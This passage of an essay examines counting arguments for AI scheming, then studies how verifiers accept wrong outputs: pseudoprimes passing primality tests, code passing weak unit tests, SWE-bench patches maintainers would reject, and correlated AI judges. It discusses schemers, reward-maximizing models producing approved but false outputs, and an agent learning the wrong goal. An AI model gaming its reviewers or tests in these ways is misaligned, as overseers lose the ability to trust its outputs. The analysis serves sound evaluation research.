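Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a problem with the comparison. Chiang and colleagues had started gradient descent from such large parameters that it almost stopped improving once it had fitted the examples. Peleg and Hein used each method to produce 2,000 small networks that told handwritten 0s from 7s, with only 16 training images. The average accuracy on new images was:

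| How the network was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random function that fits the examples (expected) | 50% |
| Guess-and-check | 82.8% |
| Gradient descent, starting as in Chiang and colleagues | 83.6% |
| Gradient descent, standard starting parameters | 96.3% |

Choosing random settings instead of random functions accounts for about 33 of the 46 percentage points between chance and the best result, and gradient descent accounts for the other 13. When Peleg and Hein started gradient descent from networks that guess-and-check had found, it improved almost all of them, even though they already fitted the examples perfectly.

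This experiment could only use small training sets, because guess-and-check soon becomes too slow as examples are added. A random function has one chance in 65,536 of fitting 16 examples with two possible labels, and each further example halves that chance. The result may not hold for larger training sets.

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that the answer can depend on a network's shape. They studied matrix factorization, a simplified model of a network that reconstructs a table of numbers from a few measurements. As the layers get wider, guess-and-check gets worse until it does no better than a setting drawn without looking at the data, while gradient descent still generalizes well. As the number of layers grows, guess-and-check improves until it is perfect, at least in the linear case they analysed. Peleg and Hein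 had found that extra layers made guess-and-check worse on small image tasks, so the effect of depth remains unclear.

In this model, randomly sampled networks generalize worse as they get wider, as the parody's counting argument predicts, but networks trained by gradient descent do not.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the conflicting experiments, which had used training sets of very different sizes. The study used training sets of intermediate size and estimated how many settings of small networks reach each combination of training and test accuracy. The advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. This is plausible given the formula above, since more examples rule out more bad settings. For large training sets, simplicity bias may therefore explain more of the success than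 Peleg and Hein's results with 16 images suggest.

### Replies to Belrose and Pope

One reply is that networks avoid overfitting partly because researchers developed better training methods after early attempts that presumably often went wrong. If so, today's success doesn't show that it was foolish to expect overfitting, and there may not yet be equally good methods against scheming.

Peleg and Hein's results give this reply some support, because better starting parameters alone raised the accuracy of networks trained by gradient descent from 83.6% to 96.3%. But Peleg and Hein deliberately left out several common methods for improving generalization, and their networks still generalized.

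Other critics replied that Belrose and Pope had refuted only the argument that counts functions. Counting programs or parameter settings correctly predicts that networks generalize, and might still predict schemers. Steven Byrnes argued in a comment on the essay that counting and simplicity are two views of the same thing, because a simple specification leaves more bits free to take any value. A program that picks up an arbitrary goal might be simpler than one that specifies helpfulness, and most arbitrary goals would be bad.

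Another commenter asked what counting still adds once we weight the possibilities. If a biased coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that it lands heads about 60% of the time. A defender answered that one can multiply the number of possibilities by their relative probability, and that most goals are misaligned under any reasonable weighting. That may be true, but nobody in the exchange calculated such a weighting for a real network. One critic who preferred to count parameter settings conceded that we don't understand them well enough to count them properly.

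Under Huemer's suggestion, the right weighting would come from the training data, the training method and the random starting parameters, which together explain the final parameters. Developers choose the distribution of the starting parameters, so nobody needs a principle of indifference to assign probabilities to them. But researchers mostly have to train networks to find out which functions result.

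The megabyte example also shows that a repaired count could still be worrying if bad programs need only slightly more code than correct ones. Some programs run the correct algorithm on anything resembling the training data and do something arbitrary on everything else. They need extra code to tell the two kinds of input apart, and each bit of that code halves their number. If ten bits are enough, there is about one such program for every thousand correct ones. If it takes 1,000 bits, these programs are too rare to matter.

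A more modest reply is that counting is a reasonable way to make a first guess. Suppose a city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, and all we know is that Bob ate out on Saturday. It is sensible to guess that he went to a Chinese restaurant. We may then learn that Bob played golf last week, though the city has far more cinemas than golf courses. That tells us very little about his taste in food. Similarly, training could favour functions that generalize without disfavouring schemers.

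This reply seems right, and it makes "no evidence" too strong a phrase for the essay's title. But it supports only a weak starting estimate, which should be replaced as soon as someone learns what Bob likes to eat.

### Sampling, imitating and maximizing

A language model normally draws its answers according to the probabilities it has learned, so the number of possible texts matters as little here as the number of functions did.

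In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges criticises the claim that no learning system could handle a fifteen-minute conversation because such a conversation has about 10^270 possible situations. Almost all of these are nonsense that no system would be likely to produce. Gyges compares the claim with the creationist argument that working proteins are too rare to have arisen by chance. Natural selection keeps small improvements rather than drawing proteins at random, and working proteins tend to resemble other working proteins, so evolution can find them even though the space of possible proteins is huge.

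This shows that a search can find rare things, but not that the things it finds are what they appear to be. Evolution also produced hoverflies, harmless insects that look enough like wasps to put off birds. Small changes that improve a disguise can accumulate just as small changes to a protein do.

The mistakes a language model makes depend largely on whether people use it to imitate or to maximize. A model that imitates careful human work well will make roughly the mistakes that careful people make, about as often. A system that maximizes a reviewer's approval instead searches for whatever text the reviewer scores highest, even if no careful person would write it.

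Many training methods fall in between. They reward a model for high scores but penalise it for moving away from its original probabilities, which Belrose and Pope compare to updating a belief on evidence. The best trade-off has a simple form:

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(score/β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model originally gives a right answer 99% of the time and a wrong answer that the reviewer scores one point higher 1% of the time. It ends up giving the wrong answer 2.7% of the time with β = 1, 60% with β = 0.2, and 99.6% with β = 0.1. The number of possible wrong answers is the same in all three cases, so the change comes entirely from selection pressure.

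Belrose and Pope themselves describe a case of this kind, in which a hospital has a language model write many plans for an operation and chooses the one that another model rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They argue that even with an enormous number of plans, the chosen one would be something like an instruction to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, rather than a plot to hack the rating model.

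They present this as a reason not to expect scheming, and it may be a good one. But a plan that gets an excellent rating and leaves the patient untreated is a convincing falsehood. Their example therefore undermines the argument about schemers but supports the counting argument's conclusion about outputs, at least under heavy selection.

If a mistake is common in the work that a model learned to imitate, the model may be more likely to produce it than the truth, even before anyone selects for approval. Generators can share such biases, as shown by the wrong programs that three unrelated models were already writing before they were trained on a leaky test suite. So anyone who replies that real systems don't search uniformly also has to find out whether a particular system leans towards right outputs or wrong ones.

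A commenter on the essay cited an experiment that shows how easily the lean can change. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, always placing the coin at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training episodes corrected this. An astronomical number of rules fitted the training data both times, so the researchers could not have predicted which one the agent would learn by counting them.

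## Composite numbers that pass a test for primes

People can count the convincing falsehoods when testing for primes, which nobody has managed to do for neural networks or research proposals. A prime is a whole number above 1 that has no divisors except 1 and itself, and every other whole number above 1 is composite. A quick test for primes accepts a few composites by mistake, and mathematicians have listed all such composites up to a very high limit. They can compare the number of these convincing falsehoods with the number of primes, which are the right answers, without making up any exponents.

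The test uses a fact that Pierre de Fermat stated in 1640. If n is an odd prime, dividing 2^(n−1) by n leaves a remainder of 1. For n = 7, 2^6 is 64, which is 9 × 7 + 1. For n = 15, 2^14 is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 must be composite. A computer can run this test on a number near 25 billion with about 35 squarings, while looking for a divisor could take about 14,500 divisions. But some composites also leave a remainder of 1.

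The smallest of these is 341, which is 11 × 31. Dividing 2^10 by 341 leaves a remainder of 1, because 2^10 is 1,024, or 3 × 341 + 1. A product of numbers that leave a remainder of 1 also leaves a remainder of 1, and 2^340 is 34 copies of 2^10 multiplied together, so 341 passes. The number raised to a power, here 2, is the base of the test. With base 3 the remainder is 56, which shows that 341 is composite.

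### The count up to 25 billion

In *The pseudoprimes to 25·10^9* (1980), Pomerance, Selfridge and Wagstaff found all 21,853 odd composite numbers up to 25 billion that pass the test with base 2.

| Odd numbers from 3 to 25 billion | Before the test | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Primes | 1,091,987,404 | 1,091,987,404 |
| Composites | 11,408,012,595 | 21,853 |

Composites outnumber primes by more than ten to one before the test, but among the numbers that pass, there are almost 50,000 primes for each composite. For the odds rule, the base rate is 8.7%, the true-accept rate is 100%, and the false-accept rate is about one in 522,000.

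So step 1 of the counting argument is false here, even though the test is fallible and takes little compute. This doesn't depend on the generator, because a number picked uniformly at random from the accepted numbers is prime 99.998% of the time. Requiring accepted numbers to be prime removes only one in 50,000, so the 2022 commenter who expected each added requirement to shrink a set enormously would also be wrong in this case.

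*Tables of pseudoprimes and related data* (Feitsma and Galway, 2013) lists all the composites below 2^64 that pass with base 2, about 119 million of them. That is over 5,000 times as many as Pomerance and colleagues found in a smaller range, but primes now outnumber them by about 3.6 billion to one. So the number of convincing falsehoods can grow even as a judge's verdicts become more reliable.

### Closer scrutiny

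Repeating Fermat's test with other bases shows that 341 is composite, but it hardly helps with Carmichael numbers, which are composites that pass with every base that shares no factor with them. One example is 652,969,351, which equals 271 × 811 × 2,971. Only about 0.5% of bases show that it is composite, so the number still passes 90% of the time when someone runs the test with 20 random bases.

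The Miller-Rabin test also checks intermediate remainders in the calculation. It relies on the fact that when n is prime, a remainder whose square leaves 1 must be 1 or n − 1. To test 341 with base 2, the computer halves 340 until it reaches an odd number, 85, and finds that 2^85 leaves a remainder of 32. Squaring gives 2^170, which leaves 1. Since 32 is neither 1 nor 340, 341 is composite.

The failed test also gives a factor. Dividing 32² by 341 leaves a remainder of 1, so 341 divides 32² − 1, which is 31 × 33, and 31 is a factor of 341. Beauchemin, Brassard and colleagues proved in *The Generation of Random Numbers That Are Probably Prime* (1988) that every base with which a composite passes Fermat's test but fails Miller-Rabin gives a factor in this way. A composite has at least as many of these bases as bases with which it passes Miller-Rabin, unless it is a power of a single prime,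 which is easy to factor anyway. Any composite with a good chance of passing Miller-Rabin is therefore easy to factor, so the most convincing falsehoods in this case are also easy to refute.

Rabin (1980), in *Probabilistic Algorithm for Testing Primality*, proved that at least three quarters of the possible bases expose any given composite. If someone draws k bases at random, the chance that all of them miss is at most

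(1/4)^k = 4^−k

For 652,969,351, 75.13% of bases reveal that it is composite, which is close to the worst case. Even so, the chance that 20 random bases all fail to do so is less than one in a trillion. The bound holds for each composite separately, so it doesn't depend on where the numbers come from.

### How likely an accepted number is to be composite

When the test uses 50 random bases, a composite number passes with probability below 2^−100. This bound limits the false-accept rate. Rabin warned against concluding from it that a number that passes is prime with probability at least 1 − 2^−100. By the odds rule, the share of accepted numbers that are composite also depends on how rare primes were among the numbers tested.

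Cryptography provides a practical example, because many encryption systems need large secret primes. Software usually finds one by drawing random odd numbers until one passes. Among odd numbers of 1,024 bits, or about 308 digits, roughly one in 355 is prime. Suppose that every composite passed each round of the test exactly a quarter of the time, the most that Rabin's theorem allows. The results would be:

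| Random bases used | Chance that a given composite passes | Share of accepted numbers that are composite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 85% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 0.03% |

Beauchemin and colleagues used the same reasoning to criticise a common argument. The computer scientist Donald Knuth had written that if someone certified a billion primes with 25 rounds each, the expected number of mistakes would be below one in a million. A billion times 4^−25 is slightly less than that, but the calculation leaves out the composites that the software has to reject along the way. Knuth's figure is still right, because most composites pass far less than a quarter of the time. For example, 42,799 passes with about 2% of bases, and 15,015 passes with none except the trivial bases 1 and n − 1. Numbers such as 79,003, which passes with 24.8% of bases, are unusual.

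Damgård, Landrock and Pomerance (1993), in *Average case error estimates for the strong probable prime test*, calculated how much this helps. They considered a program that draws odd numbers of b bits uniformly at random, tests each with k random bases, and returns the first to pass every round. For k from 3 up to b/9, and b of at least 21, the chance that it returns a composite is less than

b^(3/2) × 2^k × k^(−1/2) × 4^(2 − √(kb))

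With 1,024 bits and three rounds, a number that passes the test has a probability below 2^−89 of being composite. The corresponding figure in the table is 85%, because the table assumes that every composite passes as often as the theorem permits. The whole difference comes from averaging over the composites that the program draws, most of which almost any base would detect.

They also showed that for numbers of at least 51 bits, the chance of returning a composite is at most 4^−k. *Further investigations with the strong probable prime test* (1996) extended this bound to numbers of at least two bits. So the misreading that Rabin warned against happens to give a true answer for random numbers, but showing this required a separate proof.

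### When someone chooses the number

Taking numbers from Feitsma's list instead of drawing them at random produces a convincing falsehood every time. The test and the number of exceptions stay the same, but the precision falls from 99.998% to zero.

*From Worst to Average Case to Incremental Search Bounds* (2024) distinguishes a primality test's average-case error rate, which applies to random numbers, from its worst-case error rate, which applies to numbers that an adversary may have picked. The worst-case rate matters when one computer receives a supposed prime from another, as some methods for agreeing on a secret key allow. If the number is composite, an eavesdropper may be able to work out the key.

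In *Prime and Prejudice*, Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues (2018) examined the primality tests in widely used cryptographic software. The documentation for one program gave an error rate below 2^−80, but the researchers constructed composites that the program accepted one time in 16. The program ran fewer rounds of its test on larger numbers, which is reasonable if the numbers are random, and it ran only two on numbers the size of these composites. A sender who made 50 attempts would have a 96% chance of getting at least one such composite accepted.

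Predictable bases make the test less reliable. Some programs always took their bases from a fixed list, and others computed them from the number under test. Albrecht and colleagues constructed composites that these programs accepted every time, an error that would be extremely rare with random bases. With some of the fixed lists, extra rounds made no difference, because the composite passed with every base on the list.

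Alcantarilla Sánchez, Cottaar and colleagues (2026), in *Ours goes to 211*, constructed a composite that passes a related test, Solovay-Strassen, with each of the first 47 primes as the base. Any composite passes that test with at most half of the possible bases, so if the user instead drew 47 bases at random, this composite would have at most a one in 140 trillion chance of passing.

A fixed list of bases can be guaranteed to make no mistakes, but only within a range where someone has checked every number. Beauchemin and colleagues report that the Miller-Rabin test with bases 2, 5, 7 and 13 makes no mistakes up to 25 billion, whereas bases 2, 3, 5 and 7 wrongly accept one composite in that range.

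Rabin's bound holds again if the tester draws new random bases for each test and the sender cannot predict them. The sender then has to choose the number without knowing the bases, and at least three quarters of the possible bases will show that a composite number is composite. With 40 random bases, the chance of accepting a composite number is at most 2^−80, so even a million attempts would almost certainly all fail.

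This protection can require little computation. Massimo and Paterson (2020), in *A Performant Misuse-Resistant API for Primality Testing*, designed a test that is right with probability at least 1 − 2^−128 for every input. On random odd numbers of 1,024 bits, it was 17% faster than the existing default in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, and OpenSSL's developers adopted it. More rounds add little work on random composites because the first or second base usually shows that they are composite, as Rabin had observed in his own runs.

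Albrecht and colleagues also recommend the Baillie-PSW test, which combines one round of Miller-Rabin with a different kind of test, the Lucas test. No known composite passes both, but nobody has proved that none exists. The lack of a known counterexample is good evidence that the test is reliable, but it is weaker than a bound that also covers untested composites.

### Judging prose and research

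No comparable theorem limits how often a reviewer accepts a wrong research proposal. People have to estimate that rate from proposals they already know are wrong, and the rate may be higher for errors nobody has recognised. The estimate is least trustworthy when a system has been searching for whatever the reviewer accepts, because its outputs are then more like the sender's chosen numbers than random ones.

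Reviewers also have no equivalent to drawing a fresh base, because a second reading, or a second reader with similar training, may miss the same flaw.

Random spot checks can stop an author from predicting where the reviewer will look. But they work less well on arguments than on numbers, because a composite number fails the test for at least three quarters of all bases, while a flawed argument may contain only one error. If the error is in one line of a 1,000-line argument, a reviewer who checks 40 random lines will miss it 96% of the time.

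## Programs that pass their tests and are still wrong

Programs are easier to check than arguments, because a computer can run them. A unit test runs a program on one chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. But tests cover only some inputs, so a program that passes may be wrong on the others.

Step 1 of the counting argument is therefore true of unit tests. Anyone can turn a correct program into a convincing falsehood by adding a line that returns a wrong answer for one untested input. For a program that adds two whole numbers below 10,000 and has ten tests, there are about two trillion such lines. Language models rarely write such lines, though, so researchers have to measure how often a program that passes its tests is wrong.

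### The limit on repeated sampling

In repeated sampling, a model writes programs until one passes the tests, then submits that one. This looks like an easy way to make a weak model useful, because a computer can check the programs by running the tests millions of times.

If every attempt at a task has the same chances, a failure doesn't change the odds for the next one, so the chance that the first program to pass is correct equals the precision. In terms of the base rate p, the true-accept rate t and the false-accept rate f, that is

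tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

A model that may make only n attempts can also run out before anything passes. Since each attempt passes with probability tp + f(1 − p), its chance of ending with a correct program is

tp / (tp + f(1 − p)) × [1 − (1 − tp − f(1 − p))^n]

As n grows, this rises towards the precision. The table shows the result when the tests accept every correct program (t = 1).

| Base rate | False-accept rate | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | Limit |
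|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 33% | 51% | 51% |
| 5% | 1% | 5% | 39% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% | 1% | 6% | 9% |

With a base rate of 5%, 100 attempts include at least one correct program 99.4% of the time. The model in the first row can usually produce a correct program in that many attempts, but almost half the time a wrong one passes the tests first.

The tests' mistakes matter much less in small batches. At a base rate of 5%, ten attempts would succeed 40% of the time with perfect tests and 39% of the time with tests that have a false-accept rate of 1%. Iyengar found that, on problems from programming contests, stopping at the first program that passed had about the same success rate as drawing a fixed number of programs and picking a passing one at random, and used 5 to 25% less computing.

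The formula applies to one task at a time, so using an average false-accept rate across tasks can give the wrong limit. If the tests for half of the tasks never accept a wrong program and the tests for the other half accept 10% of them, the average false-accept rate is 5%. With a base rate of 5% for every task, the limit is 100% for the first half and 34% for the second, which averages to 67%. Applying the formula to the average rate would give 51%. Real tests seem to be uneven in this way. For most of the contest problems that Iyengar examined, the tests accepted no wrong programs, but for a few they accepted many.

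### Measuring the limit

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how often programs that pass their tests are wrong. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises, and their extended versions HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which have many more tests. They counted a program as passing if it passed the original tests, and as correct if it passed the extended tests. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per task for HumanEval+ and 50 per task for MBPP+.

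The convincing falsehoods were mostly ordinary mistakes. A model's program for returning the positive numbers in a list also cut off the decimals, turning 2.5 into 2. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Another program, meant to sort number words such as "three one three", silently dropped the repeats.

In a few cases, it is debatable whether the program is wrong. One program stopped with an error message when given an empty list, while the extended tests required it to return an empty list, and the exercise may not make clear which is right. Some programs also fail the extended tests because they are too slow on large inputs.

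Programs that passed their tests were wrong more often when weaker models had written them. As a result, in many cases a weaker model could not have matched the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, however many attempts it made.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. They gave a correct program a value of 1, subtracted a penalty of between 0 and 8 for a wrong one, and counted running out of attempts as 0. They applied no penalty for computing. When the penalty for a wrong program was 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared. With smaller penalties, the best number was much higher for some models.

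A best number of attempts exists because tasks differ. The precision for a given task doesn't change from one attempt to the next, but easy tasks produce a passing program almost at once, so the later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where the precision is low.

A simplified model in the same paper makes this concrete. Its figures are based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on HumanEval. On the 58% of tasks that are easy, 87% of its programs are correct, and on the hard ones 13% are. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Working through the first four attempts gives:

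| Attempt on which a program first passes | Share of all tasks | Share of these programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First | 67% | 16% |
| Second | 15% | 42% |
| Third | 7% | 58% |
| Fourth | 4% | 62% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, two attempts are worth making, but not a third. If it does four times as much harm, only one attempt is worth making. Above about five times, it is better not to use the model.

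The tests also missed some available evidence. When Stroebl and colleagues told models to follow rules about naming, line length and comments, the wrong programs that passed the tests broke those rules more often than the correct ones. Step 2 of the counting argument assumes that a judge cannot tell accepted outputs apart, but here a second judge who looked only at style would have had some evidence of which programs were wrong.

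### Problems that take more attempts

The same pattern appears in mathematics. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, the model Qwen3-8B wrote up to eight solutions to each problem, and a program checked whether the final answer matched a stored one. Three mathematicians with doctorates then re-marked 100 passing solutions from each of three groups of problems, without knowing which group a solution came from.

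| When a solution first passed | Passing solutions that the mathematicians rejected |
|---|---|
| Within 2 attempts | 28% |
| On attempt 3 or 4 | 35% |
| On attempts 5 to 8 | 49% |

With 100 solutions per group, chance could explain the difference between the first two rows, but hardly the difference between the first and the last. The rates are high partly because the mathematicians also rejected solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. Accepting the right output from a faulty method is a weakness in a unit test only when someone also cares how the program works.

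Two language models re-marked larger samples and showed the same trend, but rejected far fewer solutions. In the hardest group, the mathematicians rejected 49% of solutions, while one model rejected 24% and the other 13%, an almost fourfold underestimate of the problem.

The paper also explains why the share should rise. Suppose that a checker accepts every correct solution, accepts wrong ones with probability f, and passes one solution out of N. The other N − 1 must all be wrong. For every wrong solution that a checker rejects, it accepts f/(1 − f) wrong ones on average, so N − 1 rejections point to about

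f(N − 1) / (1 − f)

wrong solutions among those that passed. With a false-accept rate of 5%, the estimated chance that the single passing solution is wrong is 5% if it was one of two, 37% if it was one of eight, and 79% if it was one of 16. At one in 20 the estimate reaches 100%, because a model that never solved the problem would get about that many passes from the checker's mistakes alone.

These estimates are rough because a handful of attempts gives limited evidence of a model's ability. The paper proves that the expected share still rises with N after accounting for this uncertainty, provided the false-accept rate is the same for every problem.

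A long run of failures is therefore evidence against the program that finally passes. A user who sees only that the final program passed its tests doesn't have this evidence, so it would help if systems that sample repeatedly reported how many attempts they made.

### Why stronger models' mistakes pass more often

Iyengar reused the programs that Stroebl and colleagues had collected and measured what share of each model's wrong programs passed the original HumanEval tests. The share was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, one of the weakest of the 17 models, and 31% for GPT-4o. Ranking the models by this share gave almost exactly the same order as ranking them by accuracy. Ten models on MBPP and three on the contest problems showed the same pattern.

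Iyengar describes this as a replication of the earlier result, which is confusing because Stroebl and colleagues had found that *weaker* models produce more false passes. Both findings are right, but the papers use "false positive rate" to mean different things. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass.

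An invented example shows how the two can move in opposite directions. Let a weaker model write correct programs 20% of the time and a stronger one 90% of the time, and let the tests accept 5% of the weaker model's wrong programs and 20% of the stronger model's. Out of 1,000 programs each:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs, all of which pass | 200 | 900 |
| Wrong programs | 800 | 100 |
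| Wrong programs that pass | 40 | 20 |
| Share of passing programs that are wrong | 17% | 2% |

The stronger model's mistakes are four times as likely to pass, but it makes only an eighth as many.

A likely reason for the higher false-accept rate is that weak models often get the basic task wrong, which almost any test reveals, while strong models tend to fail only on unusual inputs. If so, the rate measures how subtle a model's mistakes are, and we should expect it to keep rising as models improve.

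That is harmless as long as the base rate rises fast enough, but even a strong model has a low base rate on the hardest problems. If the stronger model in the example attempted tasks it solves 5% of the time, and the tests still accepted 20% of its wrong programs, 79% of its passing programs would be wrong. If the base rate were the same but the tests accepted only 5% of wrong programs, as they did for the weaker model, 49% of the passing programs would be wrong. So a stronger model's passing programs may deserve less trust at the limit of its ability than a weaker model's did at its own limit.

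Adjusting the pass mark solves part of this problem for judges that give a score. Iyengar found that 16 of 19 reward models marking mathematics answers passed a stronger model's wrong answers more often than a weaker one's. After Iyengar reset the pass mark for each model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only nine did, which is what chance would produce. Unit tests have no pass mark to adjust, so the only remedy is to write better tests.

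### Patches that maintainers would reject

Most programmers work on large existing projects, which are a harder test than short exercises. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 issues, mostly bug reports, from open-source Python projects. For each issue, an AI agent writes a patch, a change to the project's code, and succeeds if the patch passes tests taken from the original developers' fix.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports reviews of these patches by people who maintain such projects. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a PR, or pull request, is a patch that someone submits to a project. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, along with 47 patches that people had written and the projects had accepted years before. Nobody told the maintainers which were which.

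The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so even good work often fails review. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The result was similar when METR also counted patches that the maintainers rated as at least 80% of the way to acceptable, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met.

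But this doesn't mean that half of the passing patches were convincing falsehoods. Maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: the patch didn't fix the issue, it broke something else, or its code had poor style or didn't follow the project's conventions. A clumsy patch that works counts as correct here. Many patches were rejected only for code quality, especially those from newer models. METR found that the change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus mostly moved patches from failing the tests to failing only on code quality.

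The comparison also put the AI models at a disadvantage, because each had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, which human contributors normally get. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may well do better. So the study is good evidence that passing tests is a much weaker standard than acceptance by a maintainer, but weaker evidence about how many passing patches are wrong.

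### What better tests find

A more direct way to find wrong patches is to write more tests. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, had a language model do this for SWE-bench Verified, for about $5 per issue on which the new tests caught something. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests.

One issue in the web framework Django required changing how it passes a password to a database program. The password has to be text, so a correct patch converts it first. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. All 25 failed a new test that used a number as the password.

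The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. If the new tests are right, 37.8% of that agent's patches were wrong, and the original tests had accepted 44% of those. By the same calculation, the second agent's drop from 77.4% to 65.4% implies that the original tests had accepted 35% of its wrong patches. Both rates are higher than the one Iyengar found for GPT-4o on short exercises.

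An earlier project, UTBoost, had also added tests written by a language model, but those rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches. Judging by those tests alone, about 1% of the patches were wrong. The measured number of convincing falsehoods depends on how hard people have looked for them, so the true share of wrong patches may be higher than 19.8%.

Yu and colleagues found more wrong patches by adding tests in two steps. They first added tests that run the code relevant to the fix, including lines that earlier tests had skipped, which lowered the agents' scores by 11.3 percentage points on average. They then had the model write deliberately wrong patches that still passed, and added tests to catch these, which increased the average drop to 14.6 points. A test can run a faulty line without exposing the fault if it doesn't check the right part of the result, and the deliberately wrong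 patches showed where such checks were missing.

The model had the official fix when it wrote its tests, so the method works for grading a benchmark but not for a new problem that nobody has solved. Harder problems don't come with better tests. On part of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark on which the best agent scored only 46%, the new tests lowered scores by 16.5 points on average.

### Tests that are too strict

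Tests based on one fix may also reject other fixes that are just as good. Such rejections lower the true-accept rate in the odds rule, and halving that rate reduces precision as much as doubling the false-accept rate does.

Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 issues by hand and found 53 for which the new tests required some detail of the official fix. They corrected those tests before calculating the 19.8%. Leaving out the 53 issues would give 1,683 rejected patches, or 15%. Yu and colleagues describe the 53 issues as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this is the share of issues with faulty tests, not the share of good patches that the tests reject.

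Some tests still seem to be too strict after the correction. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, used written rules to check the verdicts on 60 Django patches that the new tests had rejected and 30 that they had accepted. Eight of the rejected patches were correct. Seven of these had failed because of a detail that the issue doesn't mention, such as the wording of a message, and the eighth because the test was broken. Three of the accepted patches were wrong.

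That left 55 wrong patches. An AI model compared the failing tests with the issues and classified 32 of the patches as cases where the issue might not require what the test checks. Only the other 23 clearly broke a stated requirement. If the same proportions held for the whole benchmark, clearly wrong patches would make up about 7 or 8% of those that pass, instead of 20%. This is a rough guess from a small sample of one project, and a patch can be wrong without breaking a stated requirement, for example by breaking existing behavior that the bug report doesn't mention.

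The original tests can also be too strict. METR had maintainers review some patches that had failed these tests, covering 27 issues, and found a patch that should have passed for only one issue. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) checks more systematically by loosening suspicious tests and running the failed patches again. Since a looser test lets more patches through even when the original was fair, the study also loosens unflagged tests for comparison.

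*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a way to add tests without rejecting good patches. When a patch passes the existing tests but is wrong, the procedure turns the input that exposes the error into a new test. It keeps the new test only if the official fix passes it, along with every other passing patch that nobody has found to be wrong. A test that demands some quirk of the official fix would probably be dropped, because one of the other patches would fail it.

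This didn't work for 81 tasks, most often because every passing patch except the official fix was wrong, which left no independent correct patch to try the new test on. For those tasks, the counting argument's conclusion was true of the patches that models had actually written.

A faulty check can also produce such a result. Stroebl and colleagues found 28 MBPP+ tasks on which every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, whichever model wrote it. The main cause was a bug in how the extended tests compared large numbers, and the researchers excluded those tasks.

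## Wrong answers put to more judges or to a critic

Many answers don't come with tests. Developers often ask several AI models to judge such an answer, hoping one will notice what another missed. This works very well if the judges' errors are independent. Suppose 1% of a system's answers are correct, and each judge accepts every correct answer and 10% of the wrong ones. With one judge, 9% of the accepted answers are correct. If an answer has to pass every judge, each further judge multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is correct by ten, so the share of correct answers rises to 50% with two judges and 91% with three.

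If all three judges accept the same wrong answers, the precision stays at 9%. A much smaller overlap can also limit how much a panel raises the precision. The third column of this table shows the case where one wrong answer in 100 fools every judge and the judges err independently on the rest. Each judge still accepts 10% of wrong answers overall.

| Judges who must all accept | Independent errors | One wrong answer in 100 fools everyone | Identical errors |
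|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 36% | 9% |
| 3 | 91% | 48% | 9% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 50% | 9% |

In the third column, the precision stays at about 50% however many more judges of this kind join the panel.

Aksu works out how many independent checks a given precision requires. With a base rate of p, a true-accept rate of t and a false-accept rate of f, the number is

k = [log(target odds) + log((1 − p)/p)] / log(t/f)

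rounded up. Getting from 1% to 99.9% takes five judges if correct answers are ten times as likely to pass as wrong ones, and 17 if they are only twice as likely. Unanimity can also be expensive. If each judge accepts half of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones, five judges together accept only one correct answer in 32, so the system has to write about 3,200 answers for each correct one that gets through.

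### What a majority vote amplifies

Panels often go by majority instead, which rejects fewer correct answers. Iyengar studied such votes using published data in which eight AI judges had marked answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, fooled at least six of the eight judges. On average, a judge accepted 51% of the wrong answers. If the judges had erred independently, at most about 15% of the wrong answers would have fooled six or more of them.

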